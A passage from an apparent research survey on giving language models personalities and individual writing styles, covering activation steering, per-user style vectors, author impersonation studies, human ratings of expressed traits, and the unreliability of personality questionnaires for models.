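Even a perfect system would not reach 100 per cent accuracy, because two random scores lie within 10 points of each other 19 per cent of the time and nobody could reliably order such speakers. Human raters judged only ten dialogues per method, too few to distinguish 78.7 from 73.3 per cent. FATE-5's advantage over a good prompt in conversation is modest. In a separate test, it scored six points higher for accuracy but three points lower for naturalness than a numeric prompt with verbal explanations (69.0 per cent accuracy, 46.2 naturalness). On another model, Gemma 2 9B, prompting was again less accurate (65.3 against 76.3 per cent) but clearly more natural (54.1 against 39.1).

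The questionnaire results are much more striking. Cho and colleagues varied one target from 0 to 100 while keeping the others at 50, and FATE-5's scores on two questionnaires not used in its training correlated with the targets at 0.97 to 0.99. For random profiles, the recovery error on the three models was 8.9 to 12.4 points. A model that always scored 50 would have an error of $100/\sqrt{12} \approx 28.9$, the standard deviation of scores spread evenly over the scale, and three of the other methods in the table do no better than this.

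But FATE-5 was trained with rewards for answering questionnaires, and the other methods were not. New questionnaires still cover the same five traits in similar words. A model could learn to fill them in precisely without being as precise in conversation, and how far questionnaire scores measure personality at all is disputed.

### Adding a trait direction to the activations

Activation steering changes the model while it is running and needs no training. Each layer of a language model adds to a vector that the model keeps for every word. If extraverted replies shift this vector in a consistent direction, a program can shift it the same way to get extraverted replies without mentioning extraversion in the prompt.

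Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, extract ten such directions, one for each end of each Big Five trait. To find the outgoing direction, they have another language model write five pairs of instructions, one of each pair calling for outgoing behaviour and the other suppressing it, and 40 questions likely to bring it out. The model answers half of the questions under both kinds of instruction while a program records the activations at one layer. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

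$$v = \text{mean}(h_{\text{outgoing}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{suppressed}})$$

What the two sets of answers have in common, such as the subjects of the questions, largely cancels out. To steer a later conversation, the program adds the direction to the activation $h$ at that layer, multiplied by a coefficient α:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

A negative α suppresses the trait. Feng and colleagues steered the model on the remaining questions and had GPT-4.1-mini rate from 0 to 100 how strongly each answer expressed the trait.

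| Direction | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Solitary | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The model already scores near the top of the scale for dependability, so pushing it further has no effect. Its self-interest score barely changes, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training. That training does not protect against unattractive traits in general, however, since the careless direction raised the model's carelessness score from 2.8 to 96.2.

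Directions can also be added and subtracted. Steering with outgoing plus compassionate raised both extraversion and agreeableness on a questionnaire that the researchers had rewritten as concrete situations, while outgoing minus compassionate raised extraversion and lowered agreeableness. These results are much more orderly than those Oraby and colleagues got when they gave a network two personality tokens at once. Feng and colleagues call the directions approximately orthogonal, meaning that moving along one has little effect on the others, but some are related. Nervous and careless point partly the same way, perhaps because texts that describe anxious people also describe them as distracted.

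On PersonalityBench, a set of about 90 situational questions for each trait, steering scored about the same as supervised fine-tuning (9.60 and 9.61). A prompt with a description of the trait written by the model came close, at 9.43, while a prompt with a single adjective scored 8.39.

Feng and colleagues also let the strength of each trait vary during a conversation. Before every reply, the model reads the character's description and the latest message and predicts a coefficient from −2 to 2 for each trait. The program ignores small coefficients, adds up the remaining directions and steers with the sum. They tested this on 800 items, from 100 dialogues with eight successive situations each. AI judges preferred the steered reply to the unsteered one in 73 to 91 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Steered replies won 48 to 61 per cent of the time on informativeness and relevance, which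 was close to a tie. The test compared steering only with the unsteered model, so it does not show whether an instruction to sound overwhelmed would have worked as well.

One of the characters is Marcus, a harried food truck owner whom a trade association invites to its meetings. The unsteered model thanks the association politely and explains that it is a busy time. The steered model opens with "Yeah, yeah, I hear you" and complains about a broken generator and a health inspector. Neither is in the situation description, although Marcus's profile refers to equipment failures and permits. The steering changed his tone and also led the model to add new facts.

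The main weakness of activation steering is fluency. In Cho and colleagues' comparison, activation vectors made traits easy to spot, but people rated the dialogues 20.2 for naturalness, compared with 74.4 for dialogues produced with a prompt. Cho and colleagues used their own version of steering, which calculated the directions differently and added them throughout the middle half of the model's layers, whereas Feng and colleagues' PERSONA steers at a single layer. The low score therefore suggests that strong steering can make dialogue less natural, but it doesn't measure how PERSONA performs. Feng and colleagues report that steering left accuracy on general knowledge questions almost unchanged, but their system had predicted coefficients close to zero for those questions, so it was hardly steering the model.

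### Vectors for individual users

Some systems still use speaker embeddings, in the form of vectors learned for each user of a large language model. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (2025) describes several that compute these vectors from a person's history instead of starting from random numbers. UEM turns a user's data into a soft prompt, and User-LLM compresses past interactions into vectors that the language model uses as it generates text. Encoders of this kind can produce vectors for people who were not in the training data, which the Speaker Model could not do.

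*Latent Personal Memory* (Das, Amballa and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original design. Each user has a small table of learned vectors, and a network shared by all users turns the table into a soft prompt that depends on the current message. The language model itself does not change. On PersonaMem, which tests memory of a user's history, this method was up to 8.8 per cent more accurate than fine-tuning the model for the user with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights. Das and colleagues measured whether the answers were right but did not test whether they sounded like a particular person. Much of the work on personalisation also aims for correct answers, and its vectors store a user's preferences and past statements rather than their way of speaking.

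*Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (2025) aims at style. The method it introduced compares what a user wrote with what a language model writes for the same task in no particular style. If $h(y_i)$ is the activation for the user's own text on task $i$ and $h(\hat{y}_i)$ the activation for the neutral version, one simple way to get the user's style vector is to average the differences over all $n$ texts:

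$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h(y_i) - h(\hat{y}_i)\right]$$

The program then adds $s$ to the activations whenever the model writes for that user. *SteerX* (2025) describes a style vector in the same way and multiplies it by a number that sets its strength.

The subtraction is meant to separate style from topic, which the Speaker Model did not do. Both texts answer the same request, so their shared subject should cancel and leave the user's manner. Any difference in content between the user's text and the neutral model's text remains, however. If someone complains about delivery in every product review, the style vector will include those complaints along with any fondness for capital letters. A single average may also blur the different ways a person writes, so *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) groups the user's texts and calculates a separate vector for each group.

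### Imitating a person from samples of their writing

Most people who want a chatbot to write like them will paste in some of their own text. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works for 400 ordinary writers of news articles, emails, forum posts and blogs. For each writer, six language models received five writing samples and a neutral summary of another of the writer's texts, and had to write that text in the writer's style.

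Wang and colleagues evaluated the imitations with programs trained on the authors' real writing. An attribution program predicted the five most likely authors of each text, and its prediction was counted as correct if the target author was among them. A verification program predicted whether the same person wrote the imitation and the author's original. These are the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the better imitators, with and without the five samples.

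| Writing | Attribution, real texts | Attribution, five samples | Attribution, no samples | Verification, five samples | Verification, no samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 94.9% | 92.2% | 87.7% | 97.4% | 93.9% |
| Email | 79.8% | 59.6% | 28.9% | 96.4% | 86.0% |
| Forums | 89.7% | 35.6% | 19.1% | 65.9% | 53.3% |
| Blogs | 95.5% | 44.3% | 19.6% | 21.3% | 10.4% |

The model's scores on news were excellent, but it did nearly as well without any samples of the journalist's writing, because journalists cover different subjects and the summary revealed the subject. The samples helped most with email, and the imitations of blogs and forum posts were still far from the real ones. Giving the model ten samples instead of two made little difference. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made attribution worse, cutting it from 69 to 36 per cent for email, perhaps because a narrow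 selection shows less of an author's range.

Later work suggests that imitations by one model resemble each other more than they resemble their targets. In *PersonalBench*, Sawant (2026) had Qwen 3, an open model, imitate 50 bloggers using samples of their posts, a written profile of their style, or samples contrasted with other bloggers' writing. LUAR, a program trained on Reddit posts to recognise authors, then scored pairs of texts, with higher scores for pairs more likely to share an author. Real posts by the same blogger scored 0.756 on average, and real posts by different bloggers scored 0.626. The imitations scored between 0.494 and 0.508 against their targets, so they were less similar to their targets than two random bloggers were to each other. Texts that Qwen 3 wrote with no information about the blogger scored only slightly lower, at 0.484.

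The methods still had some effect, since LUAR usually distinguished pairs of imitations with the same target from pairs with different targets (an AUC of 0.918, where 0.5 is guessing). But the imitations did not closely resemble their targets, much like the sitcom characters whose networks gave them distinct voices that did not match the scripts. LUAR was trained on human writing, so its scores may exaggerate how strange machine text would seem to a reader. An AI judge, by contrast, found more of a blogger's typical traits in imitations based on a written profile than in the blogger's own posts (54 against 43 per cent). Sawant attributes this to the judge and the method both using a language model to list an author's salient traits, so the imitation contained the traits the judge would look for.

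Newer models did not close the gap. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six models available in January 2026. From 2,144 Amazon reviewers, they selected the 100 with the most consistent style, which should make imitation easier. They gave each model three of a reviewer's reviews and a new product category. An imitation succeeded if LUAR placed it closer to the samples than the threshold that best separates one reviewer from another.

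| Source of the reviews | Successful imitations | Sentences copied exactly, simple prompt | Sentences copied exactly, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% | 743 | 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% | 11 | 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% | 38 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0% | 13 | 1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 34 | 47 |
| The reviewers themselves | – | 58 | 58 |

The last row counts the sentences that reviewers repeated from one group of their own reviews to another. Gemini 3 Pro reused more than ten times as many, although the detailed prompt strictly forbade copying. It also reused sentences with small changes, such as replacing the company in one reviewer's "convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part" with "the developers". Much of the best result therefore comes from reusing the person's sentences rather than writing new ones in their style.

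Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, also found that prompted imitations did not get past established authorship checks. But this may be a limitation of prompting. Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2025 study by Alperin and colleagues in which more deliberate attacks, using open models, successfully impersonated an author up to 78 per cent of the time.

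People who know the target may be easier to fool than these programs, at least in short chats. In *IMPersona* (2025), 114 participants talked for three minutes with imitations of people they knew to varying degrees. The best imitation, a model fine-tuned on the person's messages and given a memory of them, passed as human in 44 per cent of conversations, compared with 25 per cent for the best prompted model. Fine-tuning on 500 examples was enough to beat the prompted models. According to *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), which reviews that experiment, the best predictors of whether participants noticed the imitation were how often they texted with the real person and how much they had used AI.

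Fine-tuning and memory seem to help models imitate different aspects of a person. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment, the Individual Turing Test, in which people ranked possible replies by how likely someone they knew was to have written them. Fine-tuned models were better at everyday chat style, and models that looked up the person's old messages were better at opinions and preferences. None of the methods convinced acquaintances, but they did much better with strangers.

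Wellyanto and colleagues added a human competitor. A judge who knows the target chats with the target and an impersonator at the same time and must identify the target. Their system imitated one of the researchers, using a prompt and ten years of that person's private messages. Judges picked the system over friends imitating the researcher in 7 of 10 rounds, and picked the actual researcher over the system in 13 of 20. Guessing would often produce results this lopsided (p = 0.34 and 0.26), so the experiment doesn't establish whether the system imitates the researcher better than a friend does or is less convincing than the researcher, though it does suggest that friends are not very good impersonators either.

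## Which trait differences human readers recognise

Only people who know a writer can judge whether an imitation sounds like that writer, and most human tests of persona conditioning use strangers. These readers either compare two replies and choose the one that shows more of a trait, or read one text and rate the speaker's personality. They usually recognise extraversion, but their success with the other traits depends heavily on how the text was generated and what the researchers asked.

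### Choosing between two replies

Li and colleagues' human evaluation of the Speaker Model tested whether each simulated user's factual answers were consistent with each other, rather than testing style. They chose consistency because they did not expect crowdworkers to know the truth about ordinary Twitter users. They wrote 24 pairs of related questions, such as which country and which city the speaker lives in, and collected answers from 20 simulated users. England and London would be consistent, but the UK and Chicago would not. Five judges compared each of the 480 answer pairs with a pair from the network without speaker vectors. They gave a system 2 points if it was more consistent, 1 if it was somewhat more consistent, and 0 for a tie.

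Li and colleagues averaged the five scores and divided the range from −2 to 2 into five equal bins, so an average between −0.4 and 0.4 counts as a tie and a clear win needs more than 1.2. With ties removed, the Speaker Model won 56.7 per cent of the comparisons, against 50 expected by chance. It won clearly in 6.1 per cent of cases, and the other network did so in 1.6 per cent. The speaker vectors made the stated facts slightly more consistent, but the test did not measure manner of speaking. A simulated user who always gave London as home would have scored very well even with bland wording.

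Herzig and colleagues used the same scale to test personality. They took 60 customer messages with a negative tone, because replies to such messages vary a lot. For each message, they generated one pair of replies for agreeableness and another for conscientiousness. One reply in each pair had the trait set to 0.9 and the other to 0.1, with all other traits at 0.5. Five experienced crowdworkers read definitions and examples of the traits and then compared the replies. Excluding ties, they judged the high-trait reply more expressive of the trait in 61 per cent of cases, and clearly more expressive in 17 per cent.

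The strength of this evidence depends on the number of ties, which Herzig and colleagues do not report. Two traits and 60 messages make 120 pairs. Guessing would produce a result this lopsided about 2 per cent of the time if there were no ties, but about 9 per cent of the time if half the pairs were tied. They also pooled the two traits, so readers may have recognised only one of them.

Later comparisons using large language models gave clearer results, including those in BIG5-CHAT, which had two raters, and FATE-5, which used online workers. FATE-5's raters read ten turns of dialogue on a topic chosen to bring out the trait, whereas Herzig's judges read a single reply to a complaint.

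### Rating a single text

Mairesse and Walker had 24 graduate students, all native English speakers, rate 50 restaurant texts from the version of Personage that predicts its settings from target scores. Each text aimed for an extreme score, close to 1 or 7, on two traits and a neutral 4 on the other three. The students rated only the two extreme traits, using the TIPI, and did not know that the targets were extreme. They therefore rated each trait on 20 texts, ten for each end of the scale.

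The table shows how well the students' average ratings correlated with the targets (0 is chance) and how well any two students' ratings correlated with each other. The last column is an estimate of how well a single student's ratings would match the targets.

| Trait | Average of 24 raters and target | Two raters with each other | One rater and target (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
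| Agreeableness | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Emotional stability | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Openness | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.02 | 0.34 | −0.01 |

The correlations for extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability are statistically significant. The one for openness narrowly misses significance (p = 0.07).

The students agreed with each other only modestly, at 0.34 over all the traits. An average of 24 ratings can still match the target well, because individual quirks largely cancel out. If $\bar r$ is the average correlation between two raters and $k$ the number of raters, the average match between a single rater and the target is roughly

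$$r_{\text{one}} \approx r_{\text{avg}} \sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}{k}}$$

For extraversion, this gives a single-rater estimate of 0.80 × √((1 + 23 × 0.33) / 24) ≈ 0.48. A chatbot user judges alone, as a single rater does, so 0.48 is a better guide than 0.80 to what one user would notice.

Raters can agree about a speaker's personality without perceiving the intended one. The students agreed about conscientiousness as much as about extraversion, so the texts gave them a shared impression of how careful the speaker was, but that impression was unrelated to the level Personage was meant to convey. Mairesse and Walker suggest that the expert judges whose ratings trained the program may have understood conscientiousness differently from the students, or that those ratings were too inconsistent to learn from.

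Readers can also tell the two ends of a trait apart without recognising how strongly a text expresses it. Individual students used the whole scale, but their average ratings were closer to the middle. A text with a target of 7.00 on emotional stability got an average of 5.35, and one with a target of 1.00 on agreeableness, which called a restaurant "bloody costly", got 3.27. The average difference between rating and target was 1.89 to 2.79 points, depending on the trait.

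Mairesse and Walker varied the targets slightly within each end of the scale to see whether the students noticed small differences. They found no significant correlation between targets and ratings at either end of any trait. For extraversion, the correlations were 0.01 among the introvert texts and 0.05 among the extravert ones, so the overall correlation of 0.80 comes entirely from telling introverts and extraverts apart. This was a hard test, though, because there were only ten texts at each end, their targets differed by at most about 1.5 points, and roughly half of the targets were exactly 1 or 7.

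### When readers assume the best

Oraby and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate texts from their context network, which receives 36 style settings, and some of the Personage texts from which it had learned. The workers first filled in the TIPI about themselves to show that they understood it, and five of them then rated each text. A text counted as correct if at least three of the five rated the TIPI item for the intended end of the trait, such as "Disorganized, careless" for an unconscientious text, higher than the item for the other end.

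| Intended personality | Personage's texts (10 each) | Network's texts (30 each) |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 100% | 97% |
| Extravert | 90% | 80% |
| Disagreeable | 80% | 63% |
| Agreeable | 60% | 50% |
| Unconscientious | 70% | 17% |

If workers chose at random between the two items, half of the texts would count as correct. But an equal rating for both items counts against the text, which lowers the chance level. If each worker rated the items equally one time in five and otherwise guessed, only about 32 per cent of the texts would count as correct. The network's 50 per cent for agreeable texts may therefore be better than chance, though it is a weak result.

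Workers saw 97 per cent of the network's conscientious texts as careful, but they also failed to see most of its unconscientious texts as careless. Someone who lists a pub's rating, price and location in full sentences may sound dependable whatever the style, so much of that 97 per cent may be the workers' default impression. Workers did recognise carelessness in 7 of Personage's 10 texts, so the style can be conveyed, but the network mostly failed to reproduce it in a way readers noticed.

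Expert judges had the same tendency. When they rated texts that Personage generated with hand-set rules, their average rating fell on the intended side of the scale for all the conscientious texts but only 60 per cent of the unconscientious ones, and for all the agreeable texts but only 70 per cent of the disagreeable ones. The tendency reversed only for openness, where judges recognised 90 per cent of the narrow-minded texts and 55 per cent of the open-minded ones.

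A test that includes only the pleasant end of a trait can therefore look much better than it should. Comparing two replies avoids this problem, because any general goodwill towards the speaker helps both equally. But a comparison doesn't show how strong the trait is, since readers may find one reply more agreeable than another and still consider both rude.

### Stories and answers written by large language models

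Large language models can write much longer texts in character, which gives readers more evidence of the writer's traits. In *PersonaLLM*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) assigned GPT-4 every combination of high and low levels of the Big Five traits and had it write personal stories. They chose 32 stories, one per combination, none of which named the writer's traits. Five people rated each story on every trait from 1 to 5.

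Individual raters placed the writer at the correct end of the extraversion scale 68 per cent of the time. On the other traits they were close to the study's assumed chance level of 50 per cent. A rating of 3 counted as neutral and so presumably as a miss, so guessing would probably score a little below 50. The majority vote of the five raters was more accurate, at 84 per cent for extraversion and 69 per cent for agreeableness. The raters' scores also correlated with GPT-4's answers to a personality questionnaire, at 0.64 for extraversion but only 0.22 to 0.33 for the other four traits. With 32 stories, a few unusual ones could account for much of the weaker correlations.

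Readers probably recognised extraversion in these stories more from their content than from their style. All five raters correctly identified the extravert who thrives in company, joins a crew setting up a concert and chats with the band, and the introvert who spends a rainy afternoon alone with a novel. The models gave each narrator the kind of day that such a person might have, without naming the trait.

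Jiang and colleagues report that raters who knew an AI had written the stories were less accurate, by more than 10 per cent for some traits. The correlation for extraversion dropped from 0.64 to 0.42 and that for openness was no longer significant, while agreeableness hardly changed (0.33 and 0.32). The informed raters also found the stories less personal, although they rated readability and believability about the same. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open, but people may be reluctant to attribute a personality to a program and so read the same clues with less confidence.

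Mairesse and Walker told their expert judges to imagine that a friend was speaking, which may have made the traits easier to recognise than they would be for chatbot users, who usually know that they are talking to a program.

Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality*, measured how far readers agree about the traits shown in model-written texts. Four models, including GPT-4 Omni and Claude 3 Haiku, answered questions about their preferences and views while playing a character with a given trait score. Eight annotators followed detailed instructions, and three of them rated each of about 288 texts from −2 to +2 on each trait. Agreement on whether a text showed a trait at all ranged from 0.59 for neuroticism to 0.71 for agreeableness on Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but allows more than two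 raters.

These figures suggest that careful readers can form a shared impression of a character, but they don't show that the impression matched the prompt. Three annotators could all agree that a supposedly anxious character sounds calm. The texts also repeated some of the prompts' descriptions of the traits. Annotators marked the words that led to their judgements, and 16 per cent of the language patterns in the texts came from the prompts. Claude 3 Haiku sometimes stated its assigned traits despite an instruction not to, and the researchers had to edit those answers. Readers who recognise a trait this way are responding to a stated fact about the character, not to its manner of speaking.

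Human ratings of the newest models are harder to find, partly because researchers increasingly use other models as judges. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) uses model judges to score its dialogues and acknowledges that the results do not show how people would perceive the dialogues.

### Text and speech

Yamamoto and Komatani (2026), in *Personality Expression in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, tested all five traits in conversation. They took ten extracts of ten turns each from recorded Japanese conversations between members of the public and Mei, an agent whose lines a human operator had controlled. GPT-4 rewrote Mei's lines, with adjectives in the prompt to set each trait high or low, and the other person's lines stayed the same. A hundred crowdworkers each read ten dialogues and rated Mei's personality on the Japanese version of the TIPI.

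Personage's raters also used the TIPI, so the gap between the average ratings of high and low texts can be compared across the studies. The gap would be about zero by chance and can be at most 6.

| Trait | Personage, hand-set rules (expert judges) | Personage, predicted settings (24 students) | GPT-4 dialogues (crowdworkers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 3.02 | 1.37 | 1.8 |
| Agreeableness | 2.25 | 0.91 | 3.5 |
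| Emotional stability / neuroticism | 2.67 | 1.00 | 0.2 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.82 | −0.01 | 2.0 |
| Openness | 1.32 | 0.35 | 1.2 |

Readers recognised extraversion and agreeableness in all three tests. This fits an earlier experiment described in *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026), in which chatbot users identified the same two traits from wording alone. Recognition of openness was fairly weak in every test. The results for conscientiousness and neuroticism vary so much that they must depend on the generator as well as on the readers. Different groups rated the two Personage columns, so some of the drop between them may be due to the student raters.

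Yamamoto and Komatani then reduced the five traits to three, after finding that three dimensions explained 86 per cent of the variation in observers' ratings of 155 people in videos of conversations with Mei. Observers who found someone extraverted also tended to find them open (a correlation of 0.68), while agreeableness and conscientiousness were more weakly correlated (0.34). Neuroticism formed the third dimension. In a second experiment, they set these three dimensions high or low in text, and 90 workers rated the results. In a third, 180 workers listened to dialogues in a synthetic voice, with additional cues in the speech.

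To convey high extraversion and openness, Mei said "hai" ("yes") every few seconds while the other person was talking. For high agreeableness and conscientiousness, Mei waited 3 seconds before replying, compared with half a second for the low setting. For neuroticism, Mei began every turn with a filler such as "e–" and alternated between slow and fast speech.

| Trait set high or low | Text: high | Text: low | Speech: high | Speech: low |
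|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion and openness | 4.8 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Neuroticism | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.0 |

According to the study's abstract, readers can reliably perceive extraversion and openness from text alone, but the other traits need speech. The ratings support the claim about speech only for neuroticism, where the difference was significant in speech but not in text. Agreeableness and conscientiousness were at least as recognisable in text as in speech.

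Speech did help listeners separate the traits. In text, setting extraversion and openness high also raised ratings for agreeableness and conscientiousness, with a correlation of 0.43, nearly the 0.47 for the intended trait. In speech, the unintended correlation fell to 0.09. Mei's friendly, lively phrasing in text makes her sound kind and reliable as well as outgoing, while a well-timed "hai" in speech seems to suggest only that she is sociable.

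Yamamoto and Komatani attribute the weak result for neuroticism to the lack of hesitation and tone of voice in text. But their first experiment suggests that readers can perceive neuroticism in writing. Readers rated the neurotic Mei only 3.1 for neuroticism, but gave 4.4 to the Mei with low conscientiousness and 3.9 to the Mei with low agreeableness. They were willing to see a written character as anxious or unstable, but GPT-4 did not create that impression when prompted to.

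Personage gives its neurotic characters signs of spoken hesitation, such as "Err..." and a stutter on words like "italian", and emotional stability was the trait on which Mairesse and Walker's students agreed most. Molchanova and colleagues found that most of their models sounded emotionally stable even when the prompt called for high neuroticism, but they measured this with an AI classifier that matched the human annotators worst on that trait. Fluent, helpful prose may be poorly suited to an anxious character, and a model that has learned to write it needs strong conditioning to write differently.

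### Clues that count for several traits

Readers also confuse traits because one clue can affect several impressions. When the expert judges rated texts that Personage wrote with random settings, words such as "pal" and "buddy" raised the ratings for agreeableness (a correlation of 0.33), conscientiousness (0.23), openness (0.22) and emotional stability (0.20). Readers seem to assume that a friendly speaker has other good qualities too.

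The strongest clue to extraversion was the exclamation mark (0.34), and the strongest clue to introversion was "err" (−0.23). Both are stylistic features a reader can notice in a single sentence. For agreeableness, the judges relied mostly on content. Their ratings rose with the share of favourable facts about the restaurant (0.49) and fell with the amount of negative content (−0.53). Openness had no clue stronger than 0.23. It may show more in what people do over a long time than in how they recommend a restaurant.

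Random texts also tend to contain contradictory clues, which reduces agreement. The expert judges' ratings of extraversion correlated at 0.73 for texts with hand-set rules, where all the clues point the same way, but at only 0.30 for random texts. For conscientiousness the figures were 0.42 and 0.26. Some of the apparent poor judgement by readers is therefore caused by the texts. Mairesse and Walker suggest showing raters several texts with the same settings to get more reliable ratings. That would also be closer to a real conversation, in which a user sees many replies and can discount an odd one.

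### Naming the speaker

Researchers have tested human readers less on naming the speaker than on the other two tasks. Naming the speaker is the most direct test of a speaker embedding, which is supposed to reproduce one person rather than a type. But it requires readers who know the speaker or have time to study samples of the speaker's writing. Luan and colleagues gave judges five tweets by the real person and found only a tiny advantage for the personalised model. The impersonation experiments used friends and acquaintances, but asked them whether they were talking to the real person, not which of several speakers they were talking to.

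Television characters would make the test easier, since many viewers know them well. A viewer matching replies to the six main characters of *Friends* would be right one time in six by guessing. Xing and Fernández gave this task to a classifier that received 500 replies at a time, so its results are weak evidence of what a viewer would recognise in one reply or a short chat.

An experiment with AI models in place of human readers suggests that personality can be recognised in dialogue, given enough text. *Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026) used personality questionnaires from 290 real people. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each person's scores into a description of about 1,000 words, and GPT-4.1 then played that person in a 24-question life-story interview. Other models received each interview with five descriptions, stripped of biographical details, and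 had to pick the one it was based on. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast were right about 79 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

This is far above any result from human readers, but the conditions were much more favourable. The models read a complete life story and matched it to a description rather than to a person's real speech. GPT-4.1 had read the full description before giving the interview, so it could repeat distinctive habits or examples from it, and a matching program could use these as clues. Wigler and colleagues checked that the interviews did not copy questionnaire items, but this does not rule out repetition from the description. People might do just as well with the same material, or they might lose track of five long descriptions that differ mainly in degree.

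## Questionnaires and AI judges as measures of personality

Human raters are slow and often disagree, so most recent claims that a method controls a model's personality rest on either the model's answers to a personality questionnaire or another language model's ratings of its replies.

### How a model takes a personality test

*CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical prompt. The model reads a statement about itself, such as "You love to daydream", and chooses one of five options from (A) "Very Accurate" to (E) "Very Inaccurate". Daydreaming is a sign of openness, so (A) scores 5 and (E) scores 1. As in the TIPI, *CAPE* reverses the scoring for statements that describe the low end of a trait, such as disliking poetry, and then averages the scores.

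The test produces a list of letters and no sample of the model's writing, so a developer can use it to judge style only if its scores predict how the model writes.

### Option order, wording and earlier answers

Early tests found that questionnaire scores could be meaningless. Song, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?*, gave about 1,000 statements to five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, then repeated the test with the options in reverse order. One model, GPT-NeoX, chose "Very Accurate" for 98.9 per cent of the statements. Reversing the options cut its neuroticism score from 3.60 to 2.38 and its openness score from 3.38 to 2.62. Each pair of scores adds up to about 6, as it would if the model always chose the first option.

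Average scores don't show whether a model chose the same option throughout, because the test contains statements for and against each trait, and such answers average out near the middle of the scale. GPT-NeoX's openness score of 3.38, for example, is almost the same as the human average of 3.44.

These models were trained only to predict text, but chat models, which are also trained to follow instructions, were sensitive to the wording of the prompt too. In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023), ChatGPT scored 4.48 for openness with one version and 3.32 with another.

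Most tests put each question in a fresh conversation. Sandhan and colleagues tested seven models both this way and with the earlier questions and answers kept in view, as they would be in a real chat. They varied the test in several ways, such as changing "Strongly agree" to "Completely Aligned", and measured the share of the 120 questions that got the same score in all three versions. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, keeping the earlier answers raised this share from 12 to 70 per cent when they reworded the options and from 12 to 59 per cent when they reordered them.

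The earlier answers also changed the scores, most of all for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B relied heavily on their earlier answers, and their results depended on the order of the questions. Sandhan and colleagues compare these answers to examples in a prompt, which a model tends to imitate. A model may therefore be consistent within one conversation because it copies its own pattern of answers. *PTCBENCH* (2026) found that scores were stable under neutral conditions but shifted when the prompt described a particular place or event.

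Stable scores can also be wrong. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients whose questionnaire scores were already published. The answers were identical in all 50 runs for 30 per cent of the combinations of question and condition, yet the simulated patients scored higher than the real ones.

### Whether the scores predict behaviour

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared the questionnaire scores of 12 models with their behaviour on five tasks adapted from psychology. One task measures sycophancy by testing whether a model changes its answer to a moral dilemma after seeing a user's opposing opinion. Only about 24 per cent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those ran in the direction found in people, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

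Prompting the models to adopt an agreeable persona greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness (regression coefficient 3.95) but had no detectable effect on their sycophancy (0.03, p = 0.67). Sycophancy is a strict test of an assigned personality, because a model can adopt a warmer tone without giving in to users more often, and the test would not detect that change.

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) came closer to ordinary dialogue in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*. They used 104 real questions to chatbots and advice columns, each with five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking, which linked some replies to particular traits. They then calculated how probable each reply was for a model. A model counts as extraverted if its most probable replies are the ones that extraverts identify with.

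One study ranked the five personality traits in eight open models, using two questionnaires of different lengths and the probabilities the models assigned to replies. The two questionnaires agreed well, with an average rank correlation of 0.77, but their correlations with the reply probabilities were only 0.26 and 0.11. A ranking of five items is noisy, and the results for single models ranged from −0.80 to 0.90, but the questionnaires' closer agreement with each other was statistically significant. People's questionnaire scores predicted which replies they identified with, so the replies do reflect the traits.

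Personas made the gap between questionnaire answers and reply probabilities clearer. Telling a model that it belonged to a demographic group shifted its questionnaire answers much as answers differ between real groups, but not its reply probabilities. It is also easy to guess which trait a questionnaire statement measures. When Song, Choi and colleagues rewrote the statements to make the trait less obvious, the models' answers became less consistent.

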